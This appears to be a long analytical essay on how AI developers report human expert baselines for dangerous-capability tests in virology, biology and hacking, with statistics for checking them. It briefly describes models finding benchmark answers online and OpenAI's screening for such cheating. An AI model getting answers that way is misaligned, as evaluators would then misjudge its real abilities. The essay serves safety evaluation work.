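| WMDP chemistry | 43% | 83% | 84% | 90% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| LAB-Bench practical questions, combined | None | – | – | – | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | None | – | – | – | 87.0% | 79.6% |
| Cybench | None | 43% | 39% | 53% | – | – |

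### Grok 4: "superhuman" on two tests

In the Grok 4 report, xAI reported expert scores of 38.4% on BioLP-bench and 22.1% on VCT, and concluded that the model achieves "superhuman performance" at finding problems in laboratory protocols and virology experiments. It cited the paper behind each test, so readers can trace both scores, and stated that the model answered only questions without images.

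The virologists' 22.1% covers all of VCT, including the roughly two-thirds of questions that have images, while Grok 4's 60% covers only the text questions. xAI didn't mention this difference, but it can't account for Grok 4's lead. If the virologists saw text and image questions in the same proportions as the full test, they could have scored 60% on the text questions only if they scored under 5% on the image questions.

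The answer format is a bigger uncertainty. The virologists took the multiple-response version of VCT, and xAI didn't specify which version it gave Grok 4. If it used the single-select version, the closest human comparison is the 40% average in OpenAI's o3 report, and Grok 4's lead would be 20 points instead of 38.

The "superhuman" claim is harder to defend on BioLP-bench. The 38.4% baseline is the average of a group of graduate students, so some must have scored higher, and one or two may well have beaten Grok 4's 47%. The version of Grok 4 in xAI's consumer apps scored 44%, less than six points above the students' average. On VCT, the consumer version scored 71%, much higher than the developer version. xAI didn't explain why the two versions differed or say whether either could search the web during the tests.

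xAI was careful about what the scores meant for safety. It wrote that a high score shows more ability to help with weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk", and it still added filters that block narrow topics related to biological and chemical weapons.

### Grok 4.1: seven scores and a warning

The August report included only tests on which Grok 4 beat the experts. The Grok 4.1 report adds three LAB-Bench tests, and Grok 4 trailed the human score on all of them, by 3 points on ProtocolQA, 15 on CloningScenarios and 48 on FigQA.

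xAI also named its sources this time. One sentence cites five papers for the whole column, and readers have to work out which paper belongs to which row. The VCT, BioLP-bench and LAB-Bench papers cover their own tests. For WMDP, xAI cited both the paper that introduced the questions and the RAND paper by Dev and colleagues. The second citation is the important one, because RAND's experts produced the 61% and the 43%.

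The report includes a caveat that the human baselines "likely underestimate" specialists with experience in the area of a particular question. This caveat clearly applies to BioLP-bench, where graduate students took the test, and to CloningScenarios, where many of FutureHouse's evaluators skipped problems. It applies less clearly to VCT, where the questions matched each virologist's expertise. The column doesn't show these differences, and the report doesn't give the number of people who took any of the tests, the time they had or the tools they could use.

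The oddest result was on BioLP-bench, where Grok 4.1 scored 37%, ten points below Grok 4 and one point below the students. By the August report's reasoning, the newer model was no longer superhuman at finding mistakes in protocols. xAI described the results as broadly similar to Grok 4's and wrote that the model "matches or outperforms" people on knowledge and protocol questions. A one-point gap can reasonably count as a match, but xAI should have addressed the ten-point drop.

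### Hacking, where the human score is missing

xAI used its human comparisons for opposite purposes in biology and in hacking. In biology, Grok 4's lead over the experts was a reason to add filters. In hacking, xAI judged its basic refusal policy sufficient because models remained significantly weaker than human professionals at carrying out a whole attack. A mistaken comparison there could have led it to leave out safeguards it needed, so this was the comparison that most needed evidence.

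The Grok 4 report says third-party testing found the model less capable than human professionals at carrying out full cyberattacks, but it doesn't name the testers or give any human result. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a company-wide safety policy dated 30 December, repeats the finding and adds that the tasks were realistic and required finding and chaining many exploits. This makes the claim more plausible, since a model can solve 43% of Cybench's separate puzzles and still fail at a long attack. But the framework doesn't name the testers either, or describe the professionals.

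In the Grok 4.1 report, xAI wrote that the model's Cybench result was "substantially below" the level of human experts (the report prints "experiments", presumably a slip). The report correctly leaves the human cell for Cybench empty, because the benchmark's human data are solve times, not the share of puzzles an expert can solve. Grok 4.1 scored 39%, far behind the contestants' combined result of all 40 puzzles, but no single professional had to solve them all. xAI may have been thinking of the earlier outside tests, but it cited no source for the claim.

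Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the puzzles, and xAI no longer compared it with people. The company concluded that the model doesn't substantially increase cybersecurity risk because it "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities". McCaslin and colleagues' warning about "ratcheting" applies to this kind of argument. The summer reports replace Cybench with other tests and again compare Grok only with AI models.

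### Grok 4.20: an outdated sentence and a changed score

The Grok 4.20 report repeats a sentence from the Grok 4.1 report word for word, apart from the model's name. The sentence states that the model performs worse than people on tests "such as FigQA and CloningScenarios". That was true of Grok 4.1 on both tests. Grok 4.20 still scored below the human baseline on FigQA (66% against 77%), but the report's table shows it above the baseline on CloningScenarios (67% against 60%).

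The sentence misstates the printed numbers, though it may still be right about molecular biologists. A seven-point lead is about three of the test's 41 problems, so the table shows at most that Grok 4.20 had caught up with a human score that FutureHouse itself distrusted. xAI helpfully repeated its warning that the baselines probably underestimate specialists, but a reader who skipped the table would miss that Grok 4.20 scored 22 points higher on the test than Grok 4.

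The later report omits the sentence that named the sources of the human scores and drops the RAND paper from its references, but keeps the 61% and 43% for WMDP. A reader looking for the source of those scores will find only the WMDP paper in the references, and has to go back to the Grok 4.1 report to learn that RAND was involved. The later report also leaves out the BioLP-bench paper, but its table no longer includes that test.

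Grok 4's own VCT score also changed, from 60% in the two earlier reports to 55% in this one. No other Grok 4 score in the table changed from the previous report, and xAI gave no explanation. xAI may have rerun the test with the image questions included, since the report no longer mentions a restriction to text. In that case, Grok 4 would have scored about 53% on the image questions if its score on the others stayed at 60%. That would be a little surprising for a model that scored 29% on FigQA, but the two tests use very different pictures. New test software or ordinary variation between runs could also explain the five-point drop.

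If Grok 4's new score covers the full test, the virologists' 22% is a better comparison for it than for the old score, but if the model still answered only text questions, the comparison is no better. The change also narrows the gap between models, since Grok 4.20's 54% is one point below Grok 4's new score and six points below its old one. Using the new score was right if both models took the same version of the test, but readers needed to know that it was new.

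xAI has explained such changes elsewhere. In the Grok 4.1 report, it disclosed that its earlier tests of refusals had covered only English prompts by mistake, and warned that the new results weren't directly comparable. The revised Grok 4.6 report begins with a list of changes that names the tests with corrected results. One line of that kind would have settled the question about VCT.

### From human scores to thresholds

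The next table compares what the reports give readers for judging the human comparisons.

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | Two | Seven | Six | None |
| Sources named for them | None directly, but both test papers cited | Five papers, cited together | None directly; RAND paper missing | – |
| VCT questions | Text only | Text only | Not specified | Described as multimodal |
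| Warning about the human scores | None | Probably too low for specialists | Same warning | – |
| Comparison for hacking | Human professionals, in unnamed outside tests | Human experts, without a score | Other AI models | Other AI models |
| Standard for biology | Human experts | Human experts and other AI models | Human experts and other AI models | Safety thresholds, without values |

In the Grok 4.5 report, SpaceXAI called the biology tests "safety-threshold evaluations" and described the model's knowledge as solid but "sub-threshold". A month later it wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below its framework's safety thresholds, indicating limited practical help for someone already trained in the field. The Grok 4.6 report cites the June 2026 version of the framework as the source of these thresholds.

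xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) contains no threshold values, no named capability tests and no human scores. It states that xAI reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk and adds safety margins, but it doesn't describe the tiers. The final decision reflects an overall judgement of all the evidence, including the quality of the tests and extra checks such as red-teaming by human experts. That is a defensible way to make a decision, and probably a better one than relying on a single score. It doesn't let an outsider check whether 67.4% on VCT is below the threshold.

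The December 2025 version was more specific. It listed VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench as tests that xAI uses, though the list could change. It also set two numerical limits. xAI's models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and their dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both limits concern how a model behaves, not how it compares with people, so a model could answer every VCT question correctly and still meet them. xAI wrote that it planned to add thresholds tied to other tests, but the June version has no numbers.

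Grok 4.6's VCT score is about three times the virologists' average, so "sub-threshold" can't mean below that average. It can't refer to the limit on restricted questions either, because SpaceXAI ran its knowledge tests with the safeguards switched off. If the company has a numerical threshold for VCT, it must be far above the levels that OpenAI (31%) and Anthropic (22.1%) use. A high threshold could be reasonable if it is meant to measure how much a model really helps trained people instead of how well it does on a written test, but SpaceXAI would need to publish the argument for it.

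Readers can restore some of the missing comparisons with human scores. VCT is the easiest because SpaceXAI describes it as multimodal, which suggests that the model took the full test, though the company still doesn't specify the answer format. LAB-Bench is harder because SpaceXAI merged questions on protocols, DNA sequences and cloning into one score. Readers can't combine the separate human scores of 79% on ProtocolQA and 60% on CloningScenarios without knowing how many questions came from each subject. FigQA, the only test in the April table on which people still clearly led, doesn't appear in the summer reports.

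Grok 4.5's open-ended ProtocolQA score probably can't be compared with OpenAI's human baseline. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% on SpaceXAI's version, which asks for the single most important mistake in a protocol, while OpenAI's scientists had a consensus score of 54% on OpenAI's version. But OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.4% on OpenAI's version, so SpaceXAI's questions or grading may be much easier.

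### Grok 4.7

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the launch announcement of 21 September, has no human scores and no results for VCT, WMDP or LAB-Bench. This omission means less than it would in a model card, where such scores would belong. According to xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models.

The announcement does give one biology result, 62.4% on a biosafety test by the company LatchBio. This appears to be the test described in xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), on which Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of disguised hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of routine ones. LatchBio combines the two rates into one score. xAI named the outside tester and pointed readers to LatchBio's full methods and results, which it had not done for the hacking tests of 2025. LatchBio compared Grok with other AI models. The virologists' 22.1%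 can't serve as a baseline for the LatchBio score, because that score measures how well a model separates dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

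## Expert scores repeated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 2025 to 2026

While xAI was removing human scores from its reports, OpenAI kept publishing the same few. Its expert scores for laboratory troubleshooting hardly changed between summer 2025 and the GPT-6 Astra report of September 2026, but OpenAI changed some of their labels and the way it counted its models' answers. Anthropic kept reporting the virologists' average score on VCT but came to base its safety decisions on other evidence. Google's human scores are easier to find for AI research than for biology.

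### OpenAI: old numbers, new labels

The table shows the expert scores in seven of OpenAI's reports, with the labels OpenAI gave them.

| Report | VCT | ProtocolQA, open-ended | Tacit knowledge | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Average 40% (single-select) | Consensus 54%, median 42% | Consensus 80%, 80th percentile 63% | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | "Median" 22.1% (multiple-response) | Consensus 54%, median 42% | Consensus 80%, 80th percentile 63% | 80th percentile 36.4% |
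| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | "Median" 22.1% | Consensus 54%, median 42% | Consensus 80%, 80th percentile 63% | 80th percentile 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | "Median" 22.1% | Consensus 54% | Consensus 80% | 80th percentile 36.4% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | "Median" 22.1% | Consensus 54% | Consensus 80% | 80th percentile 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Mean 22.1%, estimated 80th percentile 31% | 80th percentile 54% | Consensus 80% | 80th percentile 36.4% |
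| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Mean 22.1%, estimated 80th percentile 31% | 80th percentile 54% | Consensus 80% | 80th percentile 36.4% |

In its report on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks, OpenAI still used the single-select version of VCT and the human average of 40%. A month later, in the GPT-5 report, OpenAI switched to the multiple-response version on SecureBio's recommendation and noted that earlier reports had used an easier version. It also replaced the human score, so the experts and the models had now taken the same kind of test.

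OpenAI mislabeled the new score, 22.1%, as the "median domain expert baseline", when SecureBio had reported a mean. OpenAI repeated the mistake in its GPT-5.5 report in April 2026. In the GPT-5.6 report that July, OpenAI corrected it and gave the number of virologists, the mean, the score at the 78th percentile and its own rounding to 31%. Readers can check all of this against SecureBio's work. The description still omits the time limit and the fact that each virologist answered a tailored selection of questions.

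OpenAI had included that last detail, which is the most important caveat, a year earlier in the GPT-5 report. A table of SecureBio's own results has a row labelled "Human experts, assigned individually tailored subsets". The experts' VCT score in that row is 22.6%, half a percentage point higher than the figure elsewhere in the report. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion. The table has no human score for the text-only version of VCT.

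OpenAI also changed the number of VCT questions it reported, from 350 in July 2026 to 322 in September. The virologists' scores are for the 322-question test, so the September report matches them better. OpenAI didn't explain whether it had removed questions or corrected its description.

### The median scientist disappears

All of these reports describe the open-ended ProtocolQA baseline as coming from 19 PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory experience. Until the GPT-5.2 report of December 2025, OpenAI gave two scores for these scientists, a median of 42% and a "consensus" of 54%. In the GPT-5.4 report, OpenAI gave only the consensus score.

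GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% in July 2026, 1.5 points above the median scientist. On a test of 108 questions, that lead is less than two questions, so Sol had roughly matched the median. Someone who read only the newest report would not have known this, because OpenAI wrote only that all its models "underperform this threshold", meaning the 54%.

OpenAI had previously reported a model above the median, then withdrawn the result. In the o3 report, a version of o3 with web browsing scored 43%. Three months later, OpenAI wrote that "further decontamination efforts" had lowered this score and that no model now beat the median. Contamination means that a model finds the answers online instead of working them out. OpenAI has since said it blocks certain websites, uses a classifier to look for cheating and reviews flagged runs by hand. The scientists' score stayed at 42%, and the reports don't mention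 whether the scientists could have looked up the same pages.

In July 2026 OpenAI relabeled the 54% on ProtocolQA from a "consensus" score to an "80th-percentile" score. The two measures can differ widely. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI's experts had a consensus score of 80% and an 80th-percentile score of 63%. The new label is probably right for ProtocolQA, because it is hard to find the most common answer among 19 written explanations. But OpenAI gave no reason for the change, and the label affects the result. If 54% was a consensus score and the 80th-percentile scientist got 45%, Astra would have passed this test too, with 45.4% once OpenAI counted refusals as successes.

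### Refusals and small samples

The tacit knowledge baseline is the least documented of the four. None of the seven reports gives the number of experts behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI explained that it calculated the consensus score by grading the most common expert answer to each question. The test has 60 questions, so a score of 80% means the most common answer matched the answer key on 48 of them. On the other 12, either most experts were wrong or the key was open to dispute.

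Whether the models beat these experts has depended on how OpenAI treats refusals. In December 2025 it wrote that no tested model exceeded 80%, but that GPT-5.2 would score 83.3% if refusals counted as passes. By September 2026 it was basing the decision on the adjusted score. Astra answered 63.3% of the questions correctly and scored 90.0% with refusals added, so about 16 of the 54 questions counted as passes were ones it had declined to answer.

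This looks generous to the model, but OpenAI is trying to avoid underestimating a danger. Excluding the refused questions gives a similar result, with Astra getting about 38 of 44 right, or 86%, which is also above the experts' 80%. This isn't conclusive, because the refused questions may have been harder than the rest. The experts presumably refused nothing, and a baseline collected before models began to decline such questions gives no guidance on how to score a refusal.

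OpenAI warned readers about a related problem in the GPT-5.6 report. Its chart showed GPT-5.4's score without the adjustment, far below the scores of the newer models. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.4 scored 65% without the adjustment and 83.8% with it, so most of the apparent jump in ability came from the change in scoring.

TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, has had the most stable baseline. PhD scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, with three questions about each, and 12 other scientists took the test. OpenAI reported the same group size and the same 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, each time. It never gave the group's median score, the time allowed or the tools permitted.

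With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on very few of them, because only about three can have scored higher. If the 12 were a random sample, the third-best could plausibly rank anywhere from the 52nd to the 95th percentile of all such scientists. Astra's 48.4% is 12 points above the threshold, but without the individual scores readers can't tell whether it also beat the best person in the group.

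In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed "Human and expert baselines" among the methods OpenAI had disclosed. The listing was accurate, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI calls the same number a median one year and a mean the next. As of 24 November 2026, the list of recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included nothing on GPT-6.2, so readers can follow these labels only as far as the GPT-6 generation.

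### Anthropic: a fixed score and a different question

Anthropic has used the virologists' average of 22.1%, which it writes as 0.221, since its May 2025 report. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a VCT score of 0.574, compared with 0.483 for Claude Opus 4.6. Later Claude models scored between 0.55 and 0.59. Anthropic changed its test software, so small differences are hard to interpret, but the rapid gains had clearly stopped, with scores at more than twice the virologists' average.

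By then, few decisions depended on the comparison with virologists. In an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR explains that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. Its assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. FutureHouse's human scores on LAB-Bench, which Anthropic used as a threshold in May 2025, have the same limitation, because a model that matches ordinary biologists at reading figures may still be far from replacing a leading one.

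Anthropic's newer question is whether a model is capable of "functionally replacing rare expert talent". It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this. The VCT baseline can't settle the question, because it is an average from 36 virologists and rare experts are well above average. Anthropic also used a task from Dyno Therapeutics that involves predicting what a biological sequence does. Mythos Preview's average result was above the 75th percentile of a group from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. This comparison suits the question better than VCT does, though it covers only one specialised skill.

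Anthropic also estimates how many hours a human would need for some of its internal AI research tasks. These estimates are useful for planning, but they aren't human baselines unless someone has been timed completing the task. Overestimating the human time makes the model look better. If a company estimates 40 hours for a task that a skilled engineer could finish in 15, a model that completes it appears to have done a week's work when it has done about two days' worth.

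The estimate also depends on who the imagined engineer is. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers showed that careful estimates for a newcomer and for a team member could differ by a factor of ten, so a report should specify which engineer it assumes.

In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI described the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network as "estimated to take an expert 20 hours". GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. Because OpenAI kept the word "estimated", readers can tell that the 20 hours did not come from timing an expert. This was less clear in news coverage of the same test.

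Anthropic bases its overall judgement on AI research on a comparison with its own employees, writing that Mythos 5.1 "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Those employees are a sensible reference group because they do the work the model would have to take over. But they may get faster as they use better models, so "below our researchers" may not mean the same level in 2026 as it did in 2025.

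### Google

In its reports, Google compared both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro with METR's human professionals on RE-Bench. But Reed and colleagues found that the Gemini 2.5 Pro report gave no human score for VCT.

When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to have outscored every expert virologist who took VCT. SecureBio compares each model with the experts in the same way, so its result is probably more useful than a human average that Google might have copied into a chart.

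### How a good baseline goes out of date

The 36 virologists' scores are as accurate now as when SecureBio collected them, but the rest of the comparison changes, starting with the questions. SecureBio now has a second version of VCT. Astra scored 57.7% in SecureBio's test of that version and 57.8% on the original, so the two seem about equally hard for Astra. They may not be equally hard for people, and the virologists' score of 22.1% applies only to the original.

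Removing easy questions can distort the comparison more. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. Experts get 70% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. A model gets all of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. If the developer then drops the easy questions because they no longer separate models, the model's score falls to 40%. Comparing that with the experts' old score of 50% understates a dangerous ability, because the experts got only 20% of the remaining questions.

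New tools change which questions are hard for a model. In 2025 SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten questions from its World-Class Biology test that depended mainly on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On hard VCT questions, which depend more on laboratory experience, the agent did no better than o3. Scores from experts who had a search engine are still a reasonable comparison for an agent that browses, but a company that adds browsing, code and many hours of running time needs to check what tools and how much time the experts had.

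SecureBio's virologists could not use AI, so their scores still show how a model compares with an unaided specialist. As experts adopt AI, though, those scores gradually stop reflecting how specialists work. The unaided score is often still the right one for a safety decision, since evaluators want to know what the model adds. But if the claim is that a model could replace a laboratory's staff, it is fairer to compare the model with staff who already use AI.

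Companies usually retire a test because it is saturated, but they use the word for different situations. OpenAI wrote that TroubleshootingBench "may be approaching saturation" although Astra got fewer than half the questions right before adjustment for refusals. OpenAI was concerned that scores had stopped rising, since GPT-5.6 Sol's 48.0% was slightly below GPT-5.5's result. A plateau at 48% could mean that the remaining questions have flawed answers or that the grader is too strict. It could also mean that the remaining questions are difficult and the models haven't learned to solve them, so the test is still worth running.

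A model can reach the top percentile among experts with a score far below 100%, and higher scores then can't raise its percentile. SecureBio placed the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 it tested at the "100th percentile" on VCT, where the model scored 52.0%, and on three other biology tests. The percentile also depends on how many questions each expert answered. On World-Class Biology, one person who had answered just two questions did at least as well as the model, an exception that SecureBio noted in a caption.

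### RAND's study of worn-out questions

In August 2026, RAND published a study by Ellison and colleagues that treats saturation as a property of individual questions. They asked which new AI abilities benchmark data can reveal, and combined item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks.

In a common version of item response theory, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

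σ(a × (θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. As in METR's curve for task lengths, σ gives a chance of 50% when ability equals difficulty.

The information a question gives about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. This amount is largest when P is 50% and about one-thirteenth as large when P is 98%. A test with hundreds of questions can therefore give evaluators very little information about the newest models, because only a few of the questions are near the limit of what those models can do.

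Many dual-use biology tasks are worn out in this sense, but Ellison and colleagues found a "discriminating frontier" of tasks that still separates models. They describe the difficult tasks behind the recent gains as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". That relevance is only theorized, since the statistics can identify a difficult task but can't show that solving it would help anyone build a weapon.

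These findings suggest that a saturated test, one with high average scores, can still provide useful information. If that information comes from the difficult tasks, models should be compared with the human score on those tasks, but reports almost always give only a human average for the whole test. Groups that have tested experts could fix this with little effort, and without publishing the questions, by releasing the number of people who got each question right or by calculating a human score for any subset that evaluators choose to keep.

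With enough data, one could put people and models on the same ability scale and keep the human reference point even as the set of questions changes. I would not expect this to work perfectly, because the questions that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for models, and a single difficulty value per question can't capture that.

### Should companies keep the old score?

Keeping an old human score protects readers from the "ratcheting" that STREAM (McCaslin et al.) warned about, in which no single step looks alarming. OpenAI recognised the problem in July 2025, when it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It wrote that each recent increase in capability "may appear minor" when "considered in isolation", but that the increases could together put a model over the threshold.

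Less than a year later, OpenAI used a test that was open to this problem. In the GPT-5.5 report, it measured knowledge of biochemistry and decided in advance that a rise of 30 percentage points over GPT-5.4 would call for further investigation. The score rose 1.35 points, from 30.97% to 32.32%. But under this rule, six successive models could each gain ten points, raising the score from 31% to 91%, without triggering further investigation. OpenAI's July 2026 report no longer includes the test.

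Thresholds based on expert opinion are less stable than measured human scores. OpenAI proposed a threshold of 50% in April 2026 for a test of predicting which proteins bind to each other, then used 30% in July, citing a survey of 20 experts. The threshold for a test of designing DNA sequences rose from an 80% to a 90% win rate over a standard design program. The models were far below all four values, so the changes did not affect any result. OpenAI may have had good reasons for them, but a company that can change its threshold after seeing how models perform needs to explain its choice more carefully than one that uses the score of 12 scientists.

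The first argument for dropping a human score is that it may no longer affect any decision. Once a model scores twice the virologists' average, the next model will almost certainly exceed that average too. Repeating the comparison takes little space, but it can mislead readers into treating a wider lead on the test as a matching increase in danger. It can also give a company a reason to keep running a test that has become too easy when its staff could be building a harder one. Publishing the old score may be worse than publishing none if the questions, tools or scoring have changed since the experts took the test.

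STREAM allows a company to omit a human baseline if it explains why one would be unsuitable or impractical and gives readers another way to interpret the result. A model's large lead over the experts could reasonably be part of that explanation. But comparing the new model only with the previous one brings back the ratcheting problem. A company could avoid this by also comparing the new model with a fixed older one, run with the same software.

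A company should probably keep reporting an old human score for as long as it runs the same test, but stop using it as a threshold once models score far above it. For example, in Astra's report, OpenAI printed the old expert scores, warned that two of the four tests might be saturated, and put its new effort into harder tests for the Critical level. But those harder tests have no measured human scores, so if OpenAI retires the older tests, it will lose most of its comparisons with people.

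### New baselines in 2026

Several groups tested people again in 2026. ABC-Bench, TasteVal and the study of novices on biology tasks included new human results, and Anthropic used a baseline of 57 people for its RNA task. SecureBio has expert scores for only three of the nine tasks in ABLE, a test of whether AI agents can use specialised biology software to design proteins. Such scores are slow to renew because each task needs a specialist who knows the software, has hours to spare and agrees to work without AI.

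Each uplift trial collects a new human baseline by comparing participants who have an AI model with a control group that works without one under the same conditions. In the virology trial for Mythos Preview, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in a condition labelled "agentic Mythos Preview", according to *RSP Evaluations*. Participants who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their plans, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6.

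Such a trial comes closer to measuring how much a model helps someone who lacks the skill, which is the question behind most biology tests. It also costs far more than running VCT, and each trial has a new control group, so a company comparing two trials has to check that the participants were similar. If the 2027 control group scores 0.40 instead of 0.27, the company will need to find out whether it recruited more skilled participants, set an easier task or failed to stop participants from using AI.

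## How a reader can check a cited baseline

Most problems with a borrowed human score come to light when someone reads the model report beside the work that first reported the score. The order of the checks matters, because a margin of error is no use for a score that belongs to a different test. A reader can take six steps:

1. Find the first document in which someone describes testing the people.
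2. Confirm that it contains the number.
3. Compare the human test with the model's: version, questions, answer format, scoring, tools, time and attempts.
4. Identify the human statistic, which may be a mean, a median, the score of the top fifth, the best person's score or a group's answer.
5. Estimate the uncertainty.
6. Restate the claim so that it goes no further than the evidence.

### Finding the number and comparing the tests

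A citation often leads to the paper that introduced the questions, but someone else may have tested the people whose scores form the baseline, as RAND did for WMDP. If the cited paper reports scores only for AI models, the reader has to look elsewhere for the human results. Wei and colleagues published the data from their review of 115 human baselines, so the reader can check whether it includes the one cited.

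The number in the source should match the one in the report after rounding, as 22.1% matches 0.22, and should describe the same test. If the number isn't in the source, the company may have calculated it, as OpenAI did with its 31% for VCT, and the reader then needs the calculation too.

To compare the two tests, a reader can list their conditions in two columns and write "unknown" wherever a document doesn't state a condition, because a blank makes it easy to assume that the conditions were the same. This is important for the number of attempts, which reports often omit, because counting the best of several runs favours the model, as in Google's use of RE-Bench.

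### What a guesser would score

A random guesser is right 1/k of the time on a single-select question with k options or statements, and 1/2ᵏ of the time on a multiple-response one.

| Options or statements | Single-select | Multiple-response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

VCT questions have four to ten statements. Assuming each length is equally common, random guessing would average about 16% on a single-select version with the same number of options and under 2% on the multiple-response version.

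To remove the effect of guessing, a reader can calculate

(score − chance) / (1 − chance).

This correction for guessing is crude but useful. It treats each answer as either known or guessed blindly. It lowers a score of 54% to 39% on four-option single-select questions but only to 53% on the multiple-response version, so the same printed score can reflect quite different amounts of knowledge.

When a test has no simple formula for the chance score, researchers can measure it by running a program that responds at random. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents complete ten online psychology experiments in a web browser, and ran a program that pressed random valid keys through the same experiments. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 means matching the average human participant, the program averaged 0.159, and the four main AI models averaged 0.345 in sessions with enough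 data. The program also finished every session, which none of those models did, so finishing was not evidence of ability. In an earlier run, random play had passed several scoring rules too easily, so the researchers tightened, replaced or dropped those rules.

### Which human score is it?

Suppose ten experts score 5, 10, 12, 15, 18, 22, 25, 31, 37 and 45% on a test. Their mean is 22%, their median is 20%, their 80th percentile is about 32% and their best score is 45%. A company could truthfully call any of these four figures an "expert baseline", but a model that scores 30% beats only the mean and the median.

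A group's score can be far higher than any of these. For example, if nine virologists each judge single statements correctly 78% of the time, each working alone would get a six-statement question right about 23% of the time. If they vote on every statement and their mistakes are independent, the majority would be right on 97% of statements and about 84% of whole questions. Real experts share some misconceptions, so the gain would be smaller.

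Two groups can also have similar averages but behave very differently. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in a game about an AI development race, in which players choose a safe or an unsafe action each round. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe action 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The researchers checked the sequences of play against eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the people, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them.

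### How far off the average could be

The average of a small group of experts would have been somewhat different with other people in the group. The usual measure of this is the standard error,

s / √n,

where n is the number of experts and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much their individual scores vary. About two standard errors either side of the average give a 95% margin.

SecureBio's announcement of VCT doesn't give the standard deviation, s, but a reader can estimate it from two published figures, the mean of 22.1% and the score of 30.8% at the 78th percentile. If scores followed a bell curve, the 78th percentile would be 0.77 standard deviations above the mean, so s would be about 11 points ((30.8 − 22.1) / 0.77). The estimate is rough because SecureBio calculated its percentiles on each virologist's own selection of questions, and because scores this close to zero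 can't follow a bell curve exactly.

The next table uses the assumed 11 points for groups of different sizes. For small groups the multiplier is slightly larger than two.

| Experts | Standard error | 95% margin | Does a 6-point lead exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.7 points | 8.5 points | No |
| 12 | 3.2 points | 7.0 points | No |
| 19 | 2.5 points | 5.3 points | Barely |
| 36 | 1.8 points | 3.7 points | Yes |
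| 100 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | Yes |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many experts, which is expensive when each of them is a virologist.

A reader who distrusts the guess about s can use its largest possible value instead. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so with a mean of 0.22 among 36 people, s can't exceed about 0.42. It would be that high only if roughly a fifth of the virologists scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Even then, the standard error would be 0.07 and the margin about 0.14.

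A reader can also use a reported confidence interval to estimate how widely individual scores vary. In an example answer that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for STREAM, 15 imaginary experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Half the interval's width is 10.3 points, or about two standard errors, so the standard error is about 5. Multiplying that by the square root of 15 gives a standard deviation of about 20. One expert in six might then score above 82%, so a model at 75% would beat the average but not the strongest experts in the group.

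The standard error covers only chance variation in who took part, and it assumes that the participants were a random sample. It doesn't account for tired volunteers, missing tools or the wrong answer format, and testing more virologists would not fix those problems.

### Normalised scores

Some comparisons replace the two scores with one number. The formula that Justen used, (model − expert) / (1 − expert), is easier to interpret when rearranged as

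1 − (1 − model) / (1 − expert).

The fraction is the model's share of wrong answers divided by the experts'. If the model scores 0.54 and the experts score 0.22, the fraction is 0.46 / 0.78, or 0.59. The normalised score is then 0.41, meaning the model made 41% fewer mistakes than the experts.

If the correct expert score is 0.31, the normalised result drops to 0.33, and if it is 0.40, the result drops to 0.23, even though the model's answers haven't changed. When the error in the expert score is small, each point of error changes the result by about (1 − model) / (1 − expert)² points, which is about three-quarters of a point in this example. On a test where experts score 79% and the model scores 70%, it is almost seven points, so normalised scores are most sensitive to errors in the expert score when the experts did well.

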